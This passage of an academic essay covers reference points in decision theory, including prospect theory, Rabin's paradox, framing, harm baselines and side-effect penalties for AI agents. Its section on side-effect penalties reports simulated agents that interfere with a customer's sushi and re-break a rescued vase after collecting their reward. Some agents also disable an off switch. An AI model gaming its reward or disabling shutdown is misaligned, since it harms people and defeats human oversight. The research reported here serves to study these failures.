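The choice changes only when the reference point reaches about 481 survivors. An agent that measures from 0 and one that measures from 600 will always choose differently in this problem, however it is worded, and neither contradicts itself. The axioms don't address which reference points an agent might have reason to adopt.

### Why human choices need a moving one

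Reference dependence alone can't explain why people violate expected utility, because a fixed reference point is compatible with the theory. In *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, Wakker (2005) distinguishes a person's initial wealth, which stays constant throughout an analysis, from the reference point, which may change from one choice to the next. If probabilities are undistorted and the reference point is fixed, all the classical results of expected utility remain true, but they can fail once the reference point varies.

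Rabin's paradox concerns a coin toss that wins you $11 or loses you $10. Most people refuse it, and would probably still refuse it if they were a few thousand dollars richer or poorer. If such a person maximises the expected utility of total wealth, the next $11 is always worth less to them than the last $10. The value of an extra dollar must therefore fall to at most 10/11 of its previous level with every $21 of additional wealth. After $2,100, it is at most (10/11)^100, or about 0.00007, of what it was. Nobody's interest in money declines this fast, so something else must explain why people refuse the coin toss.

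Loss aversion explains why someone would refuse a coin toss to win $11 or lose $10, if their reference point moves with their wealth. Someone who always measures from their current wealth gives the toss a score of 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 10λ, where λ is the extra weight on losses. The score is negative whenever λ exceeds 1.1, and λ is usually estimated at around 2. But this explanation fails if the person keeps measuring from their starting wealth. Once they are $1,000 richer, both results of the toss count as gains, so they should accept if value is linear on each side of the reference point. A person who refuses at every level of wealth must therefore be moving their reference point as their wealth changes.

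Wakker also proved that a person can always prefer a gamble's average payout to the gamble itself even if their utility curve bends upwards for both gains and losses. This holds if they take the sure amount as the reference point whenever they compare it with a gamble, and if the curve is always steeper for losses than for gains. In expected utility theory, the same preference requires a curve that bends downwards, so an economist who assumed a fixed reference point would infer the wrong curve from this person's choices.

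As Bleichrodt (2006) summarizes in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set*, reference dependence can explain the common departures from expected utility only when the reference point shifts between decisions. A later experiment by Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, reported in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, supports this reading of the coin toss. They found that people's choices violate expected utility because of reference dependence, and they detected no contribution from the curvature of utility.

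### What a fixed reference point doesn't cure

The proof assumed that the agent weights each outcome by its probability. According to estimates that Wakker cites, people seem to treat a 50 percent chance of the better result as if it were about 42 percent. With those weights, the coin toss scores 0.42 × 11 − 0.58 × 10 = −1.18, so a person would refuse it at every level of wealth, even with linear utility and a fixed reference point. Distorted probabilities alone can therefore produce the same violation.

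Probability weights can also make an agent change its mind in the middle of a decision. Suppose an agent always measures from zero survivors, and parliament has only a 10 percent chance of funding any response to the disease. The agent must name its preferred programme before the vote. With undistorted probabilities, the scores would be a tenth of those in the first row of the table, and the certain programme would still win. But with the 1992 weights, a 10 percent chance counts as about 0.186 and a one-in-thirty chance as about 0.107. Naming the certain programme then scores about 20 and naming the gamble about 30, so the agent names the gamble. If parliament approves the money, the gamble scores only 93.6 against 105.9 for the certain programme, and the agent wishes it had named the other one, although it learned nothing from the vote about which programme is better. The agent has violated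 the independence axiom without any change in wording or reference point.

The agent must also apply its value function to the whole outcome. Fixing the reference point at present wealth wouldn't have helped the students whose two popular choices about money were together $10 worse than the alternatives. An agent using the 1992 function still makes both popular choices, because it scores the certain $240 at 124 and the chance of $1,000 at 109, and it scores the certain loss of $750 at −762 and the gamble at −737. Its mistake is to evaluate each payment separately, although it will end up with the sum. Expected utility theory, as Gustafsson states it, assigns utility to final outcomes, and a final outcome has to describe everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about its total wealth, it must add the payments together before measuring the distance from r.

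### When the reference point follows events

Many reference points fall between one that changes with every briefing and one that never changes. An agent's reference point might follow what it currently has, for example, or what it has come to expect. Such an agent can respect description invariance, because the facts determine r and rewording them doesn't move it. This would have protected the agent at the start of this section. Measured from the 221 survivors it already had, the gamble offers a one-third chance of 379 more and a two-thirds chance of losing all 221. That scores about −111 in either wording, so the agent would have declined.

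But a reference point that follows an agent's holdings can create a different kind of money pump. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, give an example with two goods, here called tea and coffee. A person starts with one packet of tea and three of coffee, and always measures gains and losses from what they currently have.

| Trade | Value of the change in tea | Value of the change in coffee | Total |
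|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 tea, give up 1 coffee | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| Gain 1 tea, give up 1 coffee | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| Give up 2 tea, gain 2 coffee | −14 | +17 | +3 |

Every trade looks like an improvement, and after the third the person again has one packet of tea and three of coffee. A trader could charge a small fee for each trade and then repeat the cycle. Diminishing sensitivity to losses causes this cycle. The two packets of tea were worth 12 each when the person gained them one at a time, but giving up both at once counts as a loss of only 14. Loss aversion makes each trade less attractive, but in this example it is too weak to stop the cycle.

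Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people trade in cycles like this. They think that whatever makes people measure from the status quo also makes them reluctant to leave it, which should usually prevent a cycle. They therefore propose a theory with an added condition that no series of acceptable trades may lead back to the starting point if the person strictly prefers to make the last one. They also give a family of utility functions that meet this condition. In these, preferences change with current holdings, but a stable long-run ranking underlies them, and every trade the person accepts leaves them at least as well off by that ranking. Whether someone with a moving reference point can be exploited therefore depends on how the reference point moves and on the shape of the value function.

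Even without cycles, such an agent may not have a single ranking of final outcomes. Its choice between two options can depend on which one it already has, which violates expected utility theory if the agent cares only about the options themselves. An observer may also find gaps in its ranking. Bleichrodt describes a patient whose present treatment gives 10 more years of life if they have disease A and 15 if they have disease B. One new treatment would give 8 years for A or 12 for B, and another would give 10 or 9. If the patient can always keep the present treatment and uses it as the reference point, they will never choose either new one, so their choices can't show which of the two they prefer from that reference point. Economists who define preferences by choices then have to leave the two unranked.

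### Can "being a loss" be part of the outcome?

An agent with a moving reference point might reply that its critics have described the outcomes too narrowly. *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Blow and Crawford, 2026) discusses taxi drivers who seem to have daily targets and who stop early when fares are good. They would earn more per hour by working long on good days and going home early on bad ones, so by the usual standard they are making a mistake. But a driver may care about reaching the target as well as about the money. Preferences over both levels and changes can be complete and transitive, so Blow and Crawford call this kind of reference dependence "not inherently irrational", at least if we accept that drivers think one day at a time.

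Gustafsson's definition of a final outcome allows for this. If a driver minds falling short of a target, then earning $200 after hoping for $250 is a different outcome from earning $200 after hoping for $150. Under the theory, the two outcomes can have different utilities, and the driver obeys every axiom even though the target changes from day to day.

But the same argument could be used to excuse the agent that let 48 people die. We could say that the agent treats 221 survivors described as survivors and 221 survivors described as the remainder after 379 deaths as different outcomes. Its two swaps would then involve four different outcomes, so it would not have contradicted itself. No choice could violate description invariance, because no two descriptions would refer to the same outcome.

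Wakker objects to this kind of bookkeeping. He says expected utility is mathematically compatible with counting a dollar in your right hand as worth two dollars anywhere else, or with using a currency that changes between odd and even minutes. Economists wouldn't call the resulting choices rational, and he thinks they shouldn't call choices based on changes from a moving reference point rational either. That seems too strict for the taxi driver, who may really be disappointed. But Wakker is right that the axioms alone don't distinguish the driver's disappointment from the dollar in the right hand.

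Blow and Crawford show how much freedom the wider definition gives. If the data don't allow an economist to predict where a consumer's reference point lies, some reference-dependent utility function will fit any set of purchases. Even with known reference points, almost anything fits unless the consumer's preferences stay the same among all bundles that involve gains and losses in the same goods. An economist can't use a theory that fits everything to show that someone is incoherent. With these restrictions in place, Blow and Crawford tested the model on records of New York taxi drivers. Most drivers violated the standard theory, while the reference-dependent model could account for almost all the choices of most of them. Some of this success came from the model's flexibility. After Blow and Crawford corrected for that, neither theory was clearly better overall, although the reference-dependent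 one did better for a significant fraction of the drivers.

So an agent that wants to count "being a loss" as part of an outcome needs a reason from outside decision theory to care about it. The driver has one, since the disappointment is the driver's own and lasts into the evening. An official choosing between rescue programmes could also have one if the people affected experience the result as a loss, as someone who has lost a healthy leg does. The verb used in a briefing is harder to defend as a reason, because none of the 600 people will be better or worse off for having been described as "saved".

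### Holding both preferences knowingly

Bermúdez thinks that this demand for a single valuation is sometimes mistaken. His leading example, from Greek tragedy, is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would form a cycle if Agamemnon treated the two descriptions as interchangeable, but he responds to each one separately.

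Bermúdez's argument that this is rational starts from the idea that people prefer things for reasons, and that a description can highlight some reasons while hiding others. Anyone who thinks of the act only as obedience to a goddess, or only as murder, has missed something important. A reasonable person in a complicated situation should be open to all the reasons, and Bermúdez thinks conflicting preferences can be the proper result. He doesn't extend this defence to the disease problem, which he regards as simpler. Zuradzki does, arguing that fairness and the difference between doing and allowing harm may justify the usual answers there too.

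In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, the philosopher Lau replies that Agamemnon's two preferences are only general ones. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can still order tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced, because the preference for coffee holds only when all else is equal. Likewise, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter and still conclude that the sacrifice is the better option in this case. Once he has considered everything, he judges the act the same way whatever he calls it.

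Lau accepts that adopting a frame can sometimes be useful. Some projects may succeed only if people approach them with the right attitude, for example by believing that intelligence can grow with effort. Whether such a project is worth starting can seem to depend on the frame, because the project has different consequences with that attitude than without it. If we treat the frame as part of what the agent chooses, these are two different options, and description invariance still holds.

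*Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (Fisher 2022) raises another objection. It argues that people like Agamemnon know both descriptions apply to the same outcome, so they must already have some neutral understanding of it. This undermines the claim that their preferences concern only the outcome as framed. The objection is especially strong in the case of the 221 survivors. An official who knows that "221 saved" and "379 die" are equivalent can also think of the result as 221 people alive and 379 dead. That description leaves out nothing that either wording contained, so a second look would reveal no new reason. Agamemnon's case is harder, because a neutral description such as "the girl dies and the fleet sails" doesn't tell him how to weigh a father's duty against a commander's. It does show him that he has to weigh them, since he can only act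 once.

Bermúdez answered these and other critics in *Frames and rationality* (2022), after 27 commentaries on his argument had appeared. One of them, Sher and McKenzie's *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, may offer a stronger version of his view. Sher and McKenzie point out that description invariance is a reasonable requirement only if an agent has complete preferences, and an agent may not rank every pair of options. Somebody may value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having an exact price in mind. Somebody else may be torn between caring for a parent and joining the resistance, with no higher principle to decide between them. If neither of two options is better than the other, and nothing else on the menu is better than either, the agent may choose one under one description and the other under another. Its choices then depend on the frame, but it never picks an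 option worse than another available one.

This works for a single choice but can fail in a sequence, as the opening example shows. Suppose the agent has no ranking between the gamble and 221 certain survivors, or between the gamble and 173. Each swap is then permissible, but the agent ends up with 173 survivors when it could have had 221. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that repeated choices raise further problems. The agent could protect itself by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything clearly worse. Gustafsson thinks this policy has its own difficulties, and he uses a money-pump argument to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality. Even if he is wrong, an agent with incomplete preferences needs some way to keep track of its earlier choices, which it doesn't get from following the latest wording.

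### Is the bias gone or only uniform?

Fixing r makes the agent's choices independent of the wording, but it can make the results worse. For example, a ministry might face 1,000 emergencies like the disease problem over many years and judge each one separately. Each time, it can take the gamble or save a fixed number of people for certain. The table shows how many people it would save on average, depending on how it sets its reference point. The ministry that follows the wording gets half of its briefings in terms of lives saved and half in terms of deaths. The ministry in the last column maximises the expected number of survivors.

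| Certain survivors on offer | Always measures from 0 | Always measures from 600 | Follows the wording | Maximises expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | 173,000 | 200,000 | 186,500 | 200,000 |
| 221 | 221,000 | 200,000 | 210,500 | 221,000 |

When the certain programme saves 173 people, a ministry that always measures from zero saves 13,500 fewer people than an inconsistent ministry that follows the wording of each briefing. When the programme saves 221, a ministry that always measures from 600 saves 10,500 fewer than the inconsistent one. The inconsistent ministry is too cautious on some days and too bold on others, whereas a fixed reference point biases a ministry in the same direction every time. That is an improvement if the bias happens to suit the choices the ministry faces. A consistent bias is also easier to notice and argue about, because nobody has to reconstruct how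 each briefing was worded.

Not everyone would call the lean a bias. Expected utility theory permits an agent to give up 27 expected survivors to avoid a two-thirds chance that everybody dies, and many people would think this reasonable in a single emergency. The same choice is much harder to defend as a policy for all 1,000. If the emergencies are independent, taking all the gambles has an over 99 percent chance of saving more than 173,000 people. A ministry that applied its value function to the total number of survivors would take the gambles, even with a reference point of zero. Much of what looks like an effect of the reference point here comes from judging the emergencies one at a time.

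An agent would have to change its value function to remove the reference point's influence entirely. If v is a straight line with the same slope for gains and losses, an option's score is its expected number of survivors minus r. Since r is the same for every option, it can't affect the choice. But removing diminishing sensitivity isn't enough if losses still carry extra weight. In the flood example, a planner without diminishing sensitivity might use the outcome of not diverting the river as the reference point. That planner would still score the diversion at 100 − 2.25 × 60 = −35, and would let 100 people drown to spare 60. The planner would have to give up loss aversion as well. Coherence doesn't require either change.

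## Which reference points could the agent adopt?

An agent that keeps any loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity needs a reference point. The status quo, which may seem the obvious choice, can mean two opposite things in the disease problem. It can mean the situation on the day the officials meet, when the disease hasn't arrived and all 600 people are alive. Every outcome is then a loss, and an agent using the 1992 function prefers the gamble, as it did in the lives-lost wording. The status quo could equally mean a policy of doing nothing, under which all 600 will die. The agent then prefers the certain programme, because every outcome is a gain relative to that forecast.

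The officials might also measure from what they expect to achieve. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so suppose that everyone has come to count on 200 survivors. The certain programme then brings neither a gain nor a loss and scores 0. The gamble offers a one-third chance of 400 more survivors than expected and a two-thirds chance of 200 fewer:

1/3 × 400^0.88 − 2/3 × 2.25 × 200^0.88 ≈ −93.9.

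The certain programme again scores higher, but now mostly because of loss aversion. Without the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the gamble would score about −5.6. An agent instructed to respect the status quo therefore can't tell which programme to choose until somebody decides whether the status quo is the present state of the world or what will happen if present policy continues.

### Measuring from what was expected

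Economists who apply prospect theory have used several reference points and reached conflicting predictions. Kőszegi and Rabin set out to reconcile these in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007). Someone who measures gains and losses from their current position dislikes small bets that could win or lose, but gambles to avoid a likely loss. Someone who still measures from where they stood before a recent loss accepts bad bets to get back there, like a losing bettor at the racetrack. Someone who measures from the value of the gamble they have chosen dislikes almost any risk, which fits the behavior of people who buy very expensive extended warranties.

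Kőszegi and Rabin's own proposal is that people measure from what they recently believed would happen. If w is a person's wealth and r is the wealth they expected, their utility is

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)).

The first term, m(w), is the ordinary value of having w. The second adds a sense of gain or loss, and μ is shaped roughly like the value function in prospect theory. An employee who expected a salary of $50,000 therefore feels $40,000 as a loss, even if it is more than they have ever earned.

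Suppose someone faces a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If they expected to pay nothing, the choice is between a certain loss of $55 and an even chance of losing $100, and diminishing sensitivity makes the gamble look better. If they had already budgeted $55 for insurance, buying it involves no loss, while going without it means an even chance of ending up $55 better off or $45 worse off than planned. With losses counted double, the gamble's value is 0.5 × 55 − 0.5 × 2 × 45 = −17.5, so they buy the insurance.

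People can also expect a risk instead of a fixed amount. Kőszegi and Rabin then compare each outcome with everything the person thought possible, and average the results according to the probabilities. Someone who gets $50 after expecting either nothing or $100 has gained compared with nothing and lost compared with $100. In the disease problem, the ministry might have been planning on the gamble, and so expecting 600 survivors with a probability of one third and none with a probability of two thirds. If we use the 1992 function for μ and count lives evenly in m, the two programmes tie on the first term, and the second is about −75.6 for the certain programme and −77.4 for the gamble. The certain programme still scores higher, but by less than 2 points instead of 94. This agrees with one of Kőszegi and Rabin's general results, that people mind a risk less if they were expecting it.

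Using expectations as the reference point risks circularity, because what people expect depends partly on what they intend to do. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this by allowing only plans that a person would still carry out after coming to expect them. With these numbers, the ministry can plan on the certain programme but not on the gamble, because a ministry that expected to gamble would slightly prefer the certain programme. When people commit long before the outcome, their expectations have time to adjust to the choice, so Kőszegi and Rabin evaluate each option against the expectation of that same option.

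They had little direct evidence for any of this, though they cited a study of the television show *Deal or No Deal*. Contestants who had just received bad news about their prize turned down better offers of guaranteed money than other contestants did, as if they were still comparing offers with what they had hoped to win.

An agent could adopt this rule without violating description invariance, but whoever supplies its forecasts could still influence its choices. An agent that had been told to count on 500 survivors would choose the gamble, even if it now knew the forecast was mistaken.

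### Which rules do people follow?

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, ran an experiment to find out which reference points people use. At the Technical University of Moldova, 139 students and employees each made 70 choices between gambles for money. One in three played out one of their choices for real, and their winnings averaged more than half the average weekly salary. Baillon and colleagues estimated each person's reference point together with their loss aversion, the curve of their value function and their distortion of probabilities. They considered six rules for setting the reference point, and the last column of the table applies each rule to the disease problem.

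| Rule | The person measures from | Share of people | Reference point in the disease problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | What they have before choosing | 30% | 0 or 600 survivors |
| MaxMin | The most they can be sure of getting | 30% | 200 survivors |
| Prospect itself | All the possible outcomes of the option they are judging | 20% | Each programme's own outcomes |
| MinMax | The best outcome of the less ambitious option | 10% | 200 survivors |
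| Expected value | The average outcome of the option they are judging | 6% | 200 survivors |
| Likeliest outcome | The single outcome with the highest probability | 1% | 200 survivors |

The shares are medians of separate estimates, so they don't add up to exactly 100 percent. With the 1992 function, the certain programme wins under every rule in the table, unless the status quo means that all 600 people are alive. The choice in this problem therefore depends on what "status quo" means, but not on most other disagreements about reference points.

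People who share a reference point can still choose differently. Those who used the MinMax rule typically gave losses only half the weight of gains. With that weight, the gamble scores about +30 from a reference point of 200 survivors, so these people would take it. We can predict an agent's choice from its reference point only if we also know its value function.

The experiment also avoided the ambiguity in the disease problem. Baillon and colleagues took the status quo to be a participation fee that everyone kept whatever happened. No one was about to lose money, so the present and the forecast without action were the same. The smaller shares are uncertain too. When Baillon and colleagues adopted Kőszegi and Rabin's assumption that people who compare an option with itself don't distort probabilities, the share for that rule fell from 20 to 10 percent and the share for MaxMin rose to 44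 percent. But the status quo and MaxMin together described 60 to 75 percent of people in every version of the analysis.

MaxMin also has some support from decisions that don't involve money. Baillon and colleagues cite medical studies by van Osch and others, in which people thought aloud while choosing between a guaranteed number of years of life and a gamble. Most often they took the guaranteed number as given and talked about what they could gain or lose from there.

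*Reference Point Formation*, by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, describes another experiment, which compared three candidate reference points. The status quo was again the most common, followed by the earnings that the experimenter said to expect, and then by what other participants could expect to earn on average. Many people appeared to use more than one. A ministry's briefing is similar to an experimenter's remark, so people who measure from stated expectations can still be influenced even if they aren't swayed by whether a harm is described with "saved" or "die".

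### Worse off than what?

These experiments describe how people treat their own winnings. An agent that decides what happens to others also needs a baseline for judging when it has harmed them. A counterfactual baseline is how the person would have fared if the event hadn't happened. A temporal baseline is how they were doing before it, and a moralised baseline is how they would have fared if everyone had treated them as they should.

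The three reference points lead to different judgments about the 400 people who die under programme A. Compared with having no programme, programme A harms none of them, because they would have died anyway. Compared with the day before the outbreak, all 400 are worse off, although the disease is the cause. Whether they are worse off than they should have been depends on what the ministry owed them, which isn't specified in the questionnaire.

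Each baseline also gives a strange answer in at least one case. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss the philosopher Bradley's story of Batman, who drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. On the counterfactual baseline, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway.

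A temporal baseline gives the right answer about Batman, who was alive a moment earlier. But suppose a shop assistant refuses to hand over a set of golf clubs that a customer has paid for in advance. The customer had no clubs before the refusal and has none after it, so by this baseline the customer is no worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe this case in *Counterfactual harm* and think the assistant has harmed the customer, because the assistant had an obligation to hand over the clubs. By contrast, if Alice considers giving Bob some golf clubs and then decides against it, she has failed to benefit him but hasn't harmed him.

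A moralised baseline separates these two cases, but it has trouble with a doctor who prescribes the correct drug to a patient who then has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor acted properly, so the patient is no worse off than proper treatment would have left them. Yet, as Beckers and colleagues say, the doctor clearly harmed the patient. A moralised baseline also risks circular reasoning. An agent can't use it to work out whether an act is wrong because it harms someone if the agent must first know which acts are wrong.

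### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual baseline into a formula that a computer can use. They compare the agent's action a with a default action ā. If U(a) is how well a person fares after the action and U(ā) is how well the same person would have fared after the default, the expected harm is

E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))].

The maximum prevents the gains of people who do better than they would have by default from cancelling out the losses of people who do worse. Swapping U(ā) and U(a) gives the expected benefit, and the benefit minus the harm equals the total change in expected utility.

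Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive, so an agent that cares only about survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients and benefits 40 percent, while treatment 1 harms nobody and benefits 30 percent. Richens and colleagues think doctors would rightly choose treatment 1.

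One way to make an agent avoid harm is to subtract λ times the harm from the person's utility, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. An increase in harm is then worthwhile only if it brings 1 + λ times as much benefit. In a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level could cut the expected harm by 90 percent while giving up only 2 percent of the effect.

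It is hard to know how many people a treatment harms, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out that even a randomised trial gives only upper and lower limits on that number. In its example, 50 percent of patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with treatment. These results fit a treatment that harms nobody, but they also fit one that harms 20 percent of patients. A harm-averse agent would need to know how the treatment works or make an assumption about it.

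Harm aversion works much like loss aversion, with the default action as the reference point. In the flood example, we can add up harms and benefits across the two towns. If the default is not to divert the river, diverting it benefits 100 people and harms 60. An agent with a harm aversion of 1.25 scores the diversion at 100 − 2.25 × 60 = −35 and leaves the river alone, as does the loss-averse planner without diminishing sensitivity. If the default is to divert the river, leaving it alone scores 60 − 2.25 × 100 = −165, so the agent diverts it.

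The default has even more influence in the disease problem. Suppose it is already settled whether the gamble would work, though nobody knows yet. The table shows the expected number of people each programme would benefit and harm.

| Default action | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | Benefits 200, harms 0 | Benefits 200, harms 0 |
| Certain programme | Benefits 0, harms 0 | Benefits 133, harms 133 |
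| Gamble | Benefits 133, harms 133 | Benefits 0, harms 0 |

If the ministry's default is to do nothing, neither programme can harm anyone, so harm aversion gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If either programme is the default, even the smallest amount of harm aversion is enough to make the agent stay with that programme.

Richens and colleagues leave the default to whoever asks the question, just as medical researchers choose what to compare a new drug with. They give several examples in which a patient dies. If a bystander with no duty of care gave no treatment, the natural default is no treatment, and the bystander did no harm. If a doctor withheld treatment that clinical guidelines required, the natural default is that treatment, and the doctor did cause harm. This seems sensible, but the formula alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to know about the doctor's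 duty and set the default accordingly.

### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a level of well-being as the default instead of an action. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

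They test for causation by changing the event while keeping some other facts as they were. In Batman's case, they remove the heart attack but keep the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. He then survives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

The default utility separates harming from failing to benefit. Robin isn't harmed when Batman decides not to give him golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect them. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season, the default may be that he gets one, and then the decision harms him. Likewise, a different default is the only reason that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

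Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for setting the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending their life can frame this as a disagreement about the default. In another of their examples, a patient dies after a hospital's AI system overlooks a brain tumour that a human would probably have found. The hospital argues that the system makes fewer mistakes than humans overall, so the comparison should include only outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The definition shows that they disagree about the default, but it doesn't determine which default is right.

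The assessment of harm also depends on who lists the available options. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him. Beckers and colleagues call a harm strict only if the alternative would not have been even worse. The manufacturer can argue that this harm isn't strict because the car's only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes this option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

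Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' formula, an agent who performs the default action can never cause harm. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula implies that the doctor whose patient had the allergic reaction did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that we can compare the drug with no treatment instead, and that by this comparison the doctor did cause harm.

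They in turn think a default utility is too blunt when several people act. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default has to be higher than Bob's well-being after he is robbed. But then Alice counts as harming him too, because her gift would have prevented the robbery. With default actions, we can expect Eve not to rob Bob without also expecting Alice to give him anything.

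This makes default actions better suited to assigning responsibility, but only because the default can change with the question.

An agent choosing between rescue programmes needs to set its defaults before it acts, and the people affected may disagree about what those defaults should be. Summing everyone's expected harm, as the flood calculation did, can also give counterintuitive answers, as Beckers and colleagues show in a sequel, *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

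### Agents that avoid side effects

Designers of AI agents need a baseline too if they want an agent to do its task without causing needless damage. Such an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty, so that at each step the agent receives

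reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much weight the agent gives that distance. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase because the detour is short, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

Older methods checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase cost as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which is the average loss of access to all possible states. If R(x; s) expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, then d is the average over all s of

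max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s)).

The simplest of the three baselines tested in small simulated worlds was the state in which the agent started. In one of these worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

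The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so under many versions of the penalty the intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, an agent rewarded for curing patients could have an incentive to let them die afterwards.

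Stepwise inaction, the third baseline, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. After the rescue, the baseline contains an intact vase, so the agent has no reason to break it. But a simple version misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, doing nothing at that later step wouldn't have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by simulating what would follow from each action if the agent then did nothing. With this correction, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three worlds where they tested it, including one where the agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner.

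A problem remains when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent driving along a winding road stops steering, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. An agent judged against doing nothing therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "follow the road" as the default instead, but acknowledge that such a default is hard to define for every task. The designer has to supply it, and Richens and colleagues similarly leave the choice of default to the practitioner.

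The penalty also treats losses and gains differently, because relative reachability counts only the states that become harder to reach. In a test with an off switch, agents with this penalty and the inaction baseline disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction left it alone. But penalising every change can discourage an agent from improving anything.

Turner and colleagues built on the first version of this work in 2019. They replaced the reachability of states with the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, and they used a stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted in a later revision. The same year, Shah and colleagues went back to using the starting state as the baseline, assuming that people have already arranged their surroundings as they like them. Krakovna and colleagues expected that this would again make the agent interfere, as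 it did with the sushi, wherever things change by themselves.

Several later papers compare how people fare instead of comparing states of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) recommends a definition of harm based on a default utility as a starting point for safety specifications, and sets the default at what is normal in the situation. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a human expert working alone as the baseline, so the system can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a decision that turned out to be harmless in the same circumstances.

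*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions, without a fixed default, and counts the people who do worse under the one that is better on average. In the flood example, diverting the river is better on average, so the 60 people who drown because of it count as harmed. The definition does not count the 100 people who drown if the engineers leave the river alone as harmed.

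## Does measuring from the present favour the status quo?

An agent that measures gains and losses from the present may refuse to make a change, but also refuse to undo it if someone else has already made it. Suppose a health ministry can afford either a stroke unit that saves 60 people a year or a screening programme that saves 100 other people. It scores the lives gained and lost with the 1992 function, as the planner did in the flood example. If it already runs the stroke unit, switching would gain 100 lives and lose 60, which scores about −25.1, the same as diverting the river, so it keeps the stroke unit. If it already runs the screening programme, switching would gain 60 lives and lose 100, which scores about −92.8, so it keeps the screening programme.

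To replace the stroke unit, a rival programme would have to save at least 151 people, about two and a half times as many as the unit does. Without the extra weight on losses, the ministry would choose screening whichever programme it started with. Wording has no influence here, because the reference point depends on which programme is already running. The two meanings of "status quo", which differed in the disease problem, also coincide, since the present programme continues if nobody acts.

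### People who stay put

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people behave somewhat like this ministry. In one of their questions, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some participants chose among four splits, such as 70 percent for cars and 30 percent for roads. Others learned that one split was the current budget, and saw the other three described as cuts to one programme with matching increases to the other.

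The experiments included six questions with four options each. For 17 of the 24 options, support was highest when the option was the status quo, lower when there was no status quo, and lowest when another option was the status quo. The difference between the highest and lowest support was statistically significant for 14 options. Real decisions followed a similar pattern. Teachers rarely changed how they divided their retirement contributions between funds, although changing was easy and cost almost nothing.

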